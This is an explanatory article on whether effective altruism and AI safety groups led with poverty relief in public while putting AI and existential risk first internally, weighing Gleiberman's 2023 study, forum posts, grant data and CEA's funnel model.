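# Public and internal messaging in movements concerned with existential risk and AI safety

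## The movements and the claim that they say different things inside and outside

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. It got its name in 2011 and became known for urging people to give to charities that fight disease in poor countries. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and campaigners who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The two movements share people, money and a good deal of history, though many people belong to only one. Critics of both say that the public hears about one set of aims while the leaders care most about another.

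Suppose a student goes to a campus talk about the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets and distributes them in sub-Saharan Africa. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* calls the charity the classic example of an effort that the movement approves of. She likes the argument and starts to give. A year later, at a conference, she finds that many of the most involved members work on AI, rather than malaria or any other aspect of poverty, because they think AI could end humanity. The speaker at the talk had recommended a careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, whose *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) states openly that it has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016.

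The title of Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of attracting people with one cause in order to move them to another. Salon (2022) had earlier called marketing, PR and brand management crucial to the movement's turn towards the far future. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) used the movement's own documents to argue that the AI agenda was there from the start. Defenders reply that any teacher begins with the easy case, or that people thought harder and honestly changed their minds.

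### How an argument for nets becomes an argument about AI

The step from malaria to AI seems less odd to people inside the movement, because the same principle, cause neutrality, can justify supporting both. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines cause neutrality as choosing causes by impartial assessments of impact rather than personal attachment. A cause-neutral donor whose parent died of dementia won't fund dementia research unless it is the most effective way to help people.

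Many members also accept longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. This view leads easily to a concern with existential risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to spread the idea, defines it in *Existential Risk* as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future, and that some project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. That project would save a million lives in expectation. By comparison, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the roughly $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medication in 2021 would save about 36,000 lives.

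A person can accept some steps of this argument and reject the rest. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes one member who gave mostly to the Against Malaria Foundation and thought the longtermist figures were "kind of like magic numbers". Not everyone who works on AI relies on the trillion future people, since someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade or two can worry about the people alive now. Still, the argument explains why a member who has moved from bed nets to AI may feel that her values haven't changed, while an outsider sees one cause swapped for another.

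A public message is what a movement says to general audiences, the press, voters or newcomers. An internal priority is what its leaders, funders or most engaged members think matters most, as shown by what they say to each other and how they spend their money and time. A person's entry cause is the cause that first interests her in a movement. A cause shift is a change in the cause that a person, an organisation or a whole membership puts first.

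A frame is a way of presenting an issue that specifies the problem, who is responsible and what should be done. Supporters of a law that forces companies to test their AI systems can present it to voters as protection for children, for workers or against extinction. Sometimes a frame is hard to distinguish from a sincere priority. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, ran for Congress in Oregon on economic growth and pandemic preparedness. A political action committee that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up supported him with $11 million. MIT Technology Review called both themes pillars of longtermism, but they were also ordinary goals for a candidate during a pandemic. Many locals still found them far-fetched, and Flynn lost the primary.

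### Where the organisations came from

People worried about AI and extinction organised years before effective altruism existed. SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and transhumanism (the project of using technology to change the human condition fundamentally), opened in February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. That July, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute followed at Oxford in 2005. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the rise and fall of the "influential, embattled" centre, which closed in April 2024. A readership grew around these organisations for two blogs about clear thinking, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members call themselves the rationality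 community.

From 2008 the Singularity Institute put much of its effort into LessWrong and teaching rationality, as a way to find people for its work on AI. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history by a sympathiser, judges this highly successful at bringing in committed researchers and organisers, but a distraction from the work on AI. A reader replied that the choice was deliberate. Writing about future technology had not attracted enough people who could think about it sensibly, the reader said, so Yudkowsky first built a community around good thinking, and the institute then returned to AI. Both were writing on a public forum, and neither gave any sign of thinking this was a secret.

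The charities had a different starting point. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance and found little good data on what charities achieve, set up GiveWell to do the research full time. In Oxford the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, so an academic who lived like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a lifetime. He launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Members pledged at least a tenth of their income, and EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* counts 64 people and $21 million in pledges in the first year. REF's *Giving What We Can*, a case study for the official assessment of British university research, describes the organisation as dedicated to fighting poverty in the developing world. It also lists the Future of Humanity Institute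 among the charity's supporters and says the charity's website recorded that support, so the link between the two circles was early and publicly documented.

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, named after the hours in a working life, in February 2011. That December, a group of colleagues voted on a name for an umbrella legal body for both organisations. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" from a shortlist that included "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Evidence-based Charity Association". MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014) recalls that the founders had just begun to see the importance of good marketing, but intended the Centre to have no public presence. MacAskill had thought the idea too abstract to catch on. The founders plainly thought about presentation, but the episode doesn't look like a master plan.

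Large-scale funding came through GiveWell, which in 2011 began to work with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership was named the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). GiveWell had funded only global health and development. Open Philanthropy added other causes, including existential risk, and by 2022 it had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives working with many donors as the main reason. It also acknowledges that "Open" had once stood for unusual transparency, including publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts, and that this practice had not scaled well as the organisation grew.

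The older causes still receive funding. Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million in 2026 for work that GiveWell recommends, which suggests that these causes are more than a front. But several organisations have shifted their emphasis. Giving What We Can widened its scope after 2014 to include animal welfare and the long-term future, while leaving members to choose where they gave (University of Oxford, 2022). Freitas-Groff (2017), in *The Hidden Cost of Shifting Away from Poverty*, observed that the leading organisations had turned to the far future and to building the movement itself, and that ordinary members had not followed, or not completely. 80,000 Hours went furthest. In 2025 it turned its efforts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and said it would do little or no research on careers in unrelated causes. It kept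 its older material online and denied that its values had changed.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates AI safety's move into the mainstream, and away from transhumanism, to the period from 2013 to 2022. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the field's founding ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and describes how its members moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The meaning of the term is also unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining AI safety research simply as whatever aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems fits badly with how people in the field think and talk. When a campaigner uses "AI safety" to refer to preventing extinction, a parent may well think of a child using a chatbot.

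### Four practices under one name

People use "bait and switch" to describe conduct ranging from choosing a good opening example to lying. An invented charity, Northfield Giving, illustrates the differences. It spends 70p of every pound on AI research and 30p on malaria nets, and its staff believe that AI matters most.

Its leaflet for new students accurately describes the nets in four paragraphs. A line on the back mentions "research on emerging technology", and the full accounts are on the website. This is selective emphasis, which means saying true things about the more acceptable aims and little about the less acceptable ones. A student who relies on the leaflet will misjudge the balance between these aims, even though everything in it is true.

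Northfield also runs an eight-week reading course, with poverty in week one and AI in week six, because the organisers noticed that students take the AI material better once they know the group. This is staged disclosure, which means introducing the accepted aims first and the controversial ones later, as trust or knowledge grows. It fits the funnel model of outreach, in which many people hear of a movement and progressively fewer become deeply involved. Any course has to put something first, but the order matters much more if Northfield asks students to sign a giving pledge in week four, before they reach the AI material.

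Northfield's donation page includes the sentence "Your gift goes where it does the most good." The donor imagines a child asleep under a bed net, while the staff imagine a computer laboratory. The page alone doesn't show whether this is strategic ambiguity, the deliberate use of broad language that different audiences understand differently. It is if Northfield chose the words because they allow both readings. If the staff chose them because they had not yet decided how to divide next year's budget, the sentence is simply vague, though still true.

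The comparison with the dishonest shop is exact in cases of outright deception. For example, a donor asks whether her £50 will buy nets, and a member of staff says yes, although Northfield has already assigned the money to an AI fellowship.

Each charge requires different evidence. A critic can show selective emphasis by comparing a group's leaflets with its financial accounts. Staged disclosure is visible in a syllabus, though the reason for the order may not be. Strategic ambiguity depends on intention, so proving it requires evidence such as a planning note or an email. Proving deception requires showing that someone made a statement they knew was false. Critics who have shown only selective emphasis sometimes write as though they had proved deception.

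### Why the message and the priority might differ

Even if a movement's public message clearly differs from its internal priorities, the difference could have arisen in several ways.

One possibility is that the leaders put AI or extinction first all along and deliberately promoted poverty relief because it would draw people in. A private document from before the shift would support this if leaders ranked the causes in it and gave the audience's likely reaction as their reason for saying something else publicly. An early interest in extinction isn't enough, because a philosopher could write papers about human extinction in 2007 and still think that year that bed nets were the best thing to ask people to pay for.

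Alternatively, the leaders may have sincerely changed their view. If so, there should be dated statements of their earlier opinion, an identifiable argument or event that changed it, and funding that shifted only after the opinion did. Some of this evidence exists for Karnofsky. Taillandier and colleagues recount that in 2016 he wrote that an open letter on AI and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had led to a new interpretation of the field, and admitted he had misjudged the importance of AI risk. A public admission of error has some weight because it can hurt the writer's reputation, but private letters from the same years would be stronger evidence.

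A group's priorities can also shift when hardly any of its members change their minds. Suppose 70 of 100 members put poverty first and 30 put AI first, and some years later the split is 50 to 50. This could happen because 20 people changed their minds (conversion), or because 20 who put poverty first left (attrition) and 20 newcomers who already put AI first joined (selection). Surveys of the whole membership at each date would give identical results in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same individuals over time, including those who leave.

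Finally, there may never have been one movement with one priority. On this view, effective altruism is a coalition whose parts always wanted different things, and the newcomer in the lecture hall met one part before the other. Lasting factions with their own organisations and budgets would support this view, as would open quarrels between them. Taillandier and colleagues come close to this position. They interpret the change of priorities as the outcome of struggles between conflicting moral and economic expectations, and they quote a researcher at Open Philanthropy who saw "a little bit of a disconnect" between the leadership and the rest of the community over existential risk. Figures in the movement have called it a "big tent", with room for both people who want to relieve suffering now and people who fear for the future of humanity. The coalition account is weaker at explaining why the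 public kept meeting the same part first.

These explanations can be true together. Leaders might recruit people through concern about poverty because they expect many of them to accept the arguments about extinction once they hear them. This combination is especially easy to misread because every one of those recruits could accurately describe a sincere change of mind. Evidence of the plan would have to come from what the leaders wrote to one another before the recruits arrived.

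## What movement documents show about public and internal priorities

As a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, Mollie Gleiberman spent four years reading effective altruism forums and websites, without taking part, to find what the movement's leaders had written to one another. Gleiberman saved more than 12,000 texts, and the 2023 study draws on 4,836 of them. About a quarter come from three forums: the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a small forum for utilitarians where several founders posted before the movement had a name. The rest come from sources such as personal blogs, grant databases, tax forms, syllabuses and recordings of talks, and cover more than 233 organisations. Gleiberman also used web archives to recover pages that organisations had since deleted or rewritten.

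Gleiberman did no interviews, expecting members to speak less freely to a researcher than to each other. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises members to consult it before they give interviews. When Gleiberman asked the Centre in October 2022 to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, it asked why Gleiberman wanted to know and didn't reply to the explanation. The Land Registry eventually supplied the price, £14,854,000. Without interviews, though, the people quoted in the study had no chance to explain what they had meant. Gleiberman also stayed out of private channels, so anyone who knew where to look could have read the same texts.

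### One vocabulary for two audiences

Gleiberman argues that effective altruism has had two versions from the start. Public-facing EA asks people to give to charities that help the world's poorest. Core EA, which leaders and highly engaged members discuss among themselves, is mainly about AI, existential risk and the far future, and it grew out of the transhumanism of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On Gleiberman's account, the poverty work earns trust and attracts recruits, some of whom then move on to core EA's work.

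To explain how one vocabulary could serve both versions, Gleiberman starts from the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of tactical polyvalence, that people can use the same formula for opposite purposes. "Protecting women and children", for example, can refer to sheltering families who flee a war or to the military intervention that made them flee. One way to use a formula like this is frame appropriation, in which a speaker keeps a familiar frame but gives it a specific second meaning. Another is to use glittering generalities (a term from a 1939 study of propaganda), which are pleasant words, such as "good", that audiences approve of without asking what the speaker means. These words leave the meaning open, so the speaker can later deny having promised anything in particular.

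"Impartiality" is Gleiberman's clearest example. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of the movement's giving, points out that nearly everyone would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond. He argues that we should then be willing to give the price of the shoes to save a child in a distant country, because distance makes no moral difference. In public-facing material, impartiality means ignoring distance in space, while in core discussions it mostly means ignoring distance in time. Under the longtermist argument, helping future people then usually takes priority over saving the child in the distant country.

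The meaning of "evidence" changes in a similar way. The public case for bed nets rested on randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to receive a treatment or go without it and then compare the results. No one can run such a trial on human extinction, so the core discussions rely on expected value, which multiplies how good an outcome would be by its estimated probability. Gleiberman quotes Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, telling its board in January 2013 that he had never believed evidence was the only path to doing the most good. This is compatible with GiveWell's reputation for evidence-based charity evaluation, because an adviser can recommend proven charities to donors who want proof and still think that the best opportunities are unproven. GiveWell had also announced in September 2011 a project to explore unproven opportunities, and it put the recording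 of the board meeting on its website.

An EA Forum member who discussed the study replied that the ambiguity is inherent in the movement's central idea. "Do the most good with limited resources" doesn't specify a cause, and it can lead people to support bed nets or AI work, depending on what they assume about the far future. The member conceded that this makes the movement's focus awkward to explain, and thought no description should imply that the movement supports only one side.

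This is a good reply to the charge that the words themselves are a trick. It works less well for some of the writing that made the movement famous. Todd wrote in 2013 that giving $2,000 to a charity that plants trees means an extra person dies of malaria. If that is fair to say to someone who donates to plant trees, it is also fair to say to someone who gives $2,000 to AI research. A longtermist can answer that the AI research saves more lives in expectation, but the disagreement is then about speculative probabilities, which readers of the tree example had no reason to expect. Gleiberman notes that leaders have since described poverty as merely an example that illustrated the principle, but few readers would have taken Todd's sentence that way.

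### What people in the movement wrote, 2010–2018

None of this shows that anyone chose the words for their double meaning. A critic needs an admission to show that, and a few people came close to making one.

An early example is a comment on *Efficient Charity* (2010), a post by someone who had volunteered for GiveWell. The commenter wrote that people must accept good philanthropy in uncontroversial areas before they will accept existential risk as a cause. The commenter had heard people high up in organisations like GiveWell and Giving What We Can argue explicitly for earning a reputation through success against poverty, then using it to promote work on existential risk. This is hearsay, and the commenter named no one.

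The strongest document is an exchange on Felicifia in June 2011, which Gleiberman quotes at length. A high-school student was asking about High Impact Careers, the project that became 80,000 Hours. A user called "utilitymonster", who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, wrote that the organisation's hardcore members were heavily interested in existential risk, as were perhaps 10–15% of members in general. The student objected that High Impact Careers always talked about "lives saved". Utilitymonster replied that this was exactly right, and that the project should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to existential risk if an excellent opportunity arose.

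This exchange contains most of what a critic would look for. The speaker distinguishes two audiences, recommends a different message for each, and expects resources to move later. It also predates the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gleiberman doesn't reveal who utilitymonster was, but reports that founders who posted on the same forum under their own names never challenged utilitymonster's claim to be a leader. But utilitymonster was giving a teenager on a forum an opinion about what the project ought to do, and resources would move only if an opportunity arose, which might never have happened. The post is good evidence that one leader favoured the strategy, but it doesn't record a decision by the organisation.

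MacAskill's posts from the same period are milder. In June 2012, in a Felicifia thread about donating to the Centre, he wrote that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and are often convinced later by the arguments for existential risk. That November he told a prospective donor on LessWrong that 34% of the 80,000 Hours members his team had surveyed intended to give to existential risk. The posts show that he knew about the sequence, approved of it, and used it to raise money from people who cared about extinction, but not that he designed it. A founder and trustee of the Centre made the same pitch in another LessWrong thread, adding that staff had been meeting people in the British government and preparing briefs on risks from new technologies, including AI. The meetings had come about through Giving What We Can's media coverage, so in this case at least,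 a reputation for work on poverty had given the Centre a hearing on AI.

MacAskill was also open about using his own donations as a signal. In *Where I'm giving and why* (MacAskill, 2013), he explained that he had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and several similar organisations to show support for very cost-effective charities that help people directly. He thought the best opportunities were probably elsewhere, and his three main contenders were the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and a new fund for the movement. Readers would have misjudged his priorities from the list of donations alone, but he published the explanation with it.

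By 2015 people were arguing quite openly about effective altruism's public face. Yudkowsky had written in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it raised visibility and eventually got more people involved in "the actual plot". In August 2015, replying to a Facebook post by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he argued that existential risk couldn't be the movement's public face, writing that only sending money to Africa was "immediately comprehensible as Good". Yudkowsky ran neither GiveWell nor the Centre, so his statements are better evidence of his own hopes than of those organizations' plans.

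Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had a large following in the movement, agreed with him that year. He supported AI charities, but thought that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Gleiberman contrasts this with Alexander's earlier writing about poverty. *Efficient Charity* (Alexander, 2010), a different essay from the GiveWell volunteer's, compares a donor to an Arctic explorer who can't afford every piece of equipment and has to choose what matters most. The movement's website later carried the essay as an introduction. But an opinion from 2015 doesn't show what Alexander ranked first in 2010. He also didn't keep especially quiet in public. In *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017), he told his blog's readers about conference-goers who were researching humane insecticides to reduce insect suffering, and added that they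 were nowhere near the weirdest people there.

In a 2018 discussion in the movement's public Facebook group, Jonas Vollmer was asked about Raising for Effective Giving, an organisation he had helped to lead. He answered that it prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Of the statements Gleiberman collected, this one most directly connects an internal priority, a different public message and a practical reason for the difference. It doesn't show where the money went. If the poverty charities received what donors gave them, nobody was cheated, though the donors may have been surprised to learn that the fundraisers prioritised the long-term future.

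Jan Kulveit, who organises summer programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers, described the same gap from a recruit's point of view. He had joined in 2016, when outward-facing material was mostly about poverty, and went to a conference in Oxford to find out what the core members thought. He was happy to learn that they put the far future first, since he found the reasoning sound, but the discrepancy made him uneasy. He wrote, with some exaggeration, that the communication resembled "a conspiracy or a church", with ideas that are easy to digest on the outside and very different ones further in. His complaint is more credible than an opponent's because he agreed with the conclusion and went on to work in the field.

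### How far the documents support the thesis

The most obvious objection to a theory of concealment is that the movement published the evidence. Gleiberman acknowledges this by describing the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". Even advice to keep quiet about AI appeared on a popular blog. But someone who gave £50 in 2012 after reading a newspaper profile had no reason to search Felicifia, and might not have understood a thread about "x-risk" if she had found it. The publication of these texts is therefore strong evidence against a secret conspiracy, but much weaker evidence against selective emphasis, which only requires that most newcomers don't see the other material.

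The public-facing material was also less uniform than the theory requires. Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage published an article on preventing human extinction in 2013. Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), one of the movement's two best-known introductions, ended with a chapter on existential risk that named Bostrom and discussed MIRI's case for its work. Singer treated the subject as a philosophical sideline ("If these discussions lead in strange directions, never mind"), but anyone who finished the book would have read about it. 80,000 Hours published interviews about existential risk in 2012, and its ranking put AI first in 2016, so it is hard to argue that it hid its priorities from readers of its website after that.

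Sampling is a bigger weakness. Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, posts that moderators had promoted, and posts about outreach, communication or core ideas. That is a sensible way to find out whether anyone expressed a view, but it can't show how common the view was. Suppose that 15 of 200 influential members wanted to keep AI out of public material, 15 wanted to lead with it, and the rest had never thought about it. A search for posts on communication would find the 30 members with a view and miss the other 170, and a researcher interested in double messages would naturally quote the 15 who wanted to keep AI out at greater length. Gleiberman also quotes dissenters, including Ozy Brennan, who called for people simply to name the cause they think best, but the study doesn't count how many texts support each position.

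Some leaders disagreed about the goal itself. In January 2014 Karnofsky debated the importance of the far future with Yudkowsky, and GiveWell's circle published the transcript. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014) shows Karnofsky accepting one step of the argument "for the sake of argument for a little bit". He called it "a very questionable hypothesis", and objected that estimates of how many people will live in the future are very speculative. He also doubted whether anyone should compare lives that an action allows to exist with lives that it saves. Two years later, the organisation he led made AI a priority. It would have been odd for him to argue against the man who had done most to promote that agenda if he had been secretly committed to it all along.

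Even Felicifia, where the utilitymonster exchange took place, had no agreed position. Pat (2012) started a thread there, *Why people give to developing-world charities*, asking why utilitarians gave to such charities at all. One member replied that a version of the "doomsday argument", which infers from our place in history that humanity probably won't last much longer, made extinction so certain that there was little point in trying to prevent it. Another was saving money until a better opportunity came along. These opinions are hardly mainstream, but they don't suggest that members were carrying out a common plan.

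### "Always so" or mission drift?

Gleiberman argues that longtermism was on effective altruism's agenda from the beginning, and that only the communication strategy changed. Gleiberman wrote the study partly to correct the account journalists gave in 2022. They described effective altruism as a movement of frugal people who bought bed nets, which drifted from its mission into longtermism after some members took their reasoning to an extreme and money arrived from Silicon Valley. Commentators called longtermism a "recent outgrowth", or even a "sect".

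The journalists' story starts too late. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and he was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he came up with the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007. Bostrom helped create the charity's first logo. Beckstead co-founded the charity's first American chapter in 2010 and spoke to reporters about ending global poverty. By 2011 he was also writing a dissertation on existential risk, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, which he finished in 2013. Profiles of him in those years described his interest in poverty but not his interest in existential risk.

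But Gleiberman goes further, concluding that the founders and core leaders considered poverty relief "merely a first step" in converting recruits to AI safety. The facts about Ord and Beckstead don't establish that. Both had pledged to give at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries, which is a lot to give if they were only pretending to care about it. Someone worried about extinction could still sincerely choose poverty charities, especially when few organisations working on extinction could use a student's spare money. Gleiberman accepts that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that poverty relief was only ever a way to recruit people, unless the founders believed that recruiting them this way was the most good they could do.

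pappubahry, a member who watched from a distance as the movement's priorities changed, recalls in *All of pappubahry's Comments + Replies* that leaders drove the shift, not ordinary members. In this account, a minority who came from LessWrong had always thought AI was supremely important. That opinion seemed unusually common inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some people discussed this on Facebook around 2014. This is one person's impression, but it fits the other documents well. Concern with extinction was early and probably strong at the Oxford organisations, while Karnofsky resisted it for years at GiveWell. Most ordinary donors seem to have held neither view.

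*Buying Good*, a critical post on the EA Forum, describes a different kind of drift. Its author attended a summit for student members where questions about the meaning of "effective" were written on the walls as ice-breakers. The post argues that the ideology drifted because leaders deliberately left "good" and "effective" open to interpretation, so almost any cause could come to count as effective. That would explain how the movement could change direction under the same name without anyone planning it. It doesn't explain why the movement turned towards AI, and the obvious reason is that people who already cared about AI were involved early on.

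MacAskill's publicity for *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book arguing for longtermism, helped spread the story of a recent shift toward that view. He wrote in the *New York Times* that it had taken him a long time to come around to longtermism, and that the thought of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold". On Twitter he contrasted the new book with *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 introduction to the movement, which was about helping the extreme poor. In the new book, he said he had tried to make the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier.

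A decade earlier, however, he was telling people on Felicifia, with approval, that newcomers often came to accept the arguments for existential risk. By the end of 2013, two years before *Doing Good Better* came out, he rated a centre for the study of existential risk above the poverty charities he had just given to. This doesn't make the publicity false, since "initially" could refer to 2009, and someone can think existential risk is a promising cause long before accepting that the far future is a key moral priority. But the publicity was selective. Readers would reasonably have concluded that he worked on poverty until the arguments changed his mind, and they would have missed the years when he promoted poverty work in public while taking existential risk at least as seriously.

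There was also an argument that year about which version of the message to use, now that AI was openly part of it. Alexander thought that talk of the far future put people off needlessly, since AI might kill people who are alive today. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case in *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*. He argued that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in our lifetimes, and engineered diseases at least a 0.1% chance, then nobody needs moral philosophy to see why the work matters. His suggested pitch still opens with humanitarian successes, including the eradication of smallpox and the high-yield wheat that prevented famines, before turning to the risks.

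MacAskill replied to Alexander that the movement should promote a variety of "memes that we believe", see which ones catch on, and choose between them according to the person and the context. Gleiberman takes this as confirmation that the philosophy is secondary and that leaders want whatever message produces the result. But MacAskill specified memes that the movement believes. A doctor who thinks a patient should stop smoking might mention cancer to one patient and money to another without deceiving either. The practice becomes misleading when the listener would have acted differently if told the speaker's main reason. By April 2026, students were unlikely to miss that reason. 34th Street's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature about the revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced the movement's young members as people determined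 to rescue humanity from AI.

### Where the money went

Grants are a useful check on what a movement says about its priorities. In 2021 Todd estimated that donors connected with effective altruism had given about $416 million in 2019, three years after 80,000 Hours started ranking AI first. About 44% went to global health, about 10% to risks from AI, and roughly another 10% to biosecurity. If poverty relief were only a front, one would expect a small, visible budget for bed nets and a much larger one for AI.

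Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, about two-thirds of the total it had directed to AI risk by 2022. The comparison is rough because it sets one year of funding against several, and the AI total has grown since.

Gleiberman looks instead at what the movement spent on itself. Organisations in and around it spent more than $44 million on buildings for retreats, workshops and conferences, including a $22.8 million grant to buy and renovate Wytham Abbey. Open Philanthropy dated that grant to December 2021 but didn't add it to its public database until February 2023. Other grants paid for co-working spaces, university courses and fellowships for teenagers. Donors who had read that the price of a new laptop could save a child's life had good reason to be shocked. Even so, one year of the GiveWell money was about four times the amount spent on all those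 buildings.

Grant data can't reveal motive, and some of the documents that discuss it are awkward for the movement. Oliver Habryka, who helped to allocate one of its long-term funds, wrote in 2021 that his main reason for not focusing entirely on longtermism was that doing so would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. Chris Leong, a long-standing member, had worried in 2017 that the movement would lose credibility if too many people stopped working on poverty. Habryka's reason is partly moral, since he thought the movement owed something to people who had trusted its public message, while Leong's is closer to public relations. A family that receives a malaria net benefits equally whether the funder cared about malaria, a promise or a reputation, but the motive matters to a donor who wants to know what the movement values.

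### A private email for comparison

All of these documents were written for an audience. A case from outside effective altruism gives an example of stronger evidence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish their work. On 2 January 2016, one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to three others, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup."

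Sutskever gave the flattering word "open" a private meaning, predicted that OpenAI would share less over time, and named recruitment as a reason to keep sharing for now. He was writing to the people who could make the decision, only three weeks after the launch. The email is an unusually clear example of strategic ambiguity, but Sutskever was also responding to a real safety worry, that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous system. Outsiders also know about the email only because OpenAI released it in March 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so OpenAI chose which messages people would see.

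Nobody has published an equivalent from the founders of effective altruism, but Gleiberman's documents prove that some influential people favoured leading with poverty because it was easier to accept, and expected or hoped that recruits would then move to existential risk. Utilitymonster and Yudkowsky said so in almost those words. MacAskill's posts show only that one leader was pleased with this pattern. The evidence about Karnofsky before 2014 suggests the opposite, and there is mostly no evidence about the hundreds of people who ran local groups or gave talks about malaria.

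It is even harder to tell whether the approach worked. Gleiberman quotes members who joined because of poverty and later took up existential risk, and infers that the strategy appears effective. One of them wrote in 2022 that the change had taken several years, but that he "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". One would expect to find people like him on the EA Forum, since those who heard about AI and left have mostly stopped posting. Other members came from LessWrong already convinced. The 34% of surveyed 80,000 Hours members who planned to give to existential risk in 2012 could have been persuaded after joining because of poverty, or could have been reading Yudkowsky since 2008.

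## How organisations have introduced and disclosed their priorities

Handbooks, strategy papers and announcements are better evidence of what newcomers encountered than leaders' forum posts, which show what some people hoped newcomers would come to believe. This is because organisations presented these documents to thousands of people and sometimes had to defend them afterwards. Most come from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, funds and advises local groups, and publishes its introductory handbook.

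### The funnel

The Centre for Effective Altruism told its mailing list in *CEA update, May 2018* that it had been publishing the simple models it used to plan its work. Its *The Concentric Circles model* sorts people by engagement, meaning how well they know effective altruism's ideas, how much they act on them and how involved they are in the community.

A student who has never encountered effective altruism but might like it is part of the audience. She becomes a follower after spending a couple of hours on it, perhaps by subscribing to the newsletter and going to one or two local events. She finds the ideas plausible but doesn't yet act on them. Participants have spent a couple of days on effective altruism or made a commitment such as a trial giving pledge. Contributors have spent weeks or months on it and will make significant sacrifices. They may have taken the full Giving What We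 Can pledge or run a local group. Core members have dedicated their careers to doing the most good, either by working for an aligned organisation or by earning money to give away while staying involved. Members of the leadership have the same commitment and also run the major organisations or lead the movement's thinking.

These levels don't measure how much good a person does. The Centre's example is Bill Gates, who has probably had more impact than nearly everyone in the movement but isn't in the core because he isn't very engaged with it.

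The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The funnel model* adds the programmes that move people from one level to the next. Staff borrowed the idea from sales, where a firm tries to turn many casual visitors into a few repeat customers, though they thought building a community required more cooperation than selling. The newsletter and local groups turned members of the audience into followers. Local groups, Giving What We Can and smaller conferences turned followers into participants, and the larger EA Global conferences and internships turned participants into contributors. The Centre concentrated on helping contributors join the core, through grants, events and individual coaching. It didn't try to influence directly who became a leader. It also didn't focus on people who had only just heard of the movement, so many of them got their first impression from local groups.

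No level in the model requires commitment to a particular cause. A surgeon who gives most of her income to malaria charities and keeps up with the movement's debates could be a core member. The funnel alone is therefore not evidence of a plan to shift people's focus from poverty to AI, but it begins to have that effect if most of the jobs at the bottom are in AI and organisers judge themselves by how many people get there. *A model of an EA group*, a guide written mainly for student organisers, describes people leaving the funnel either through "leakage" or out of the bottom, as deeply engaged individuals in high-impact careers. Which careers count as high-impact depends on the causes the organiser ranks highest.

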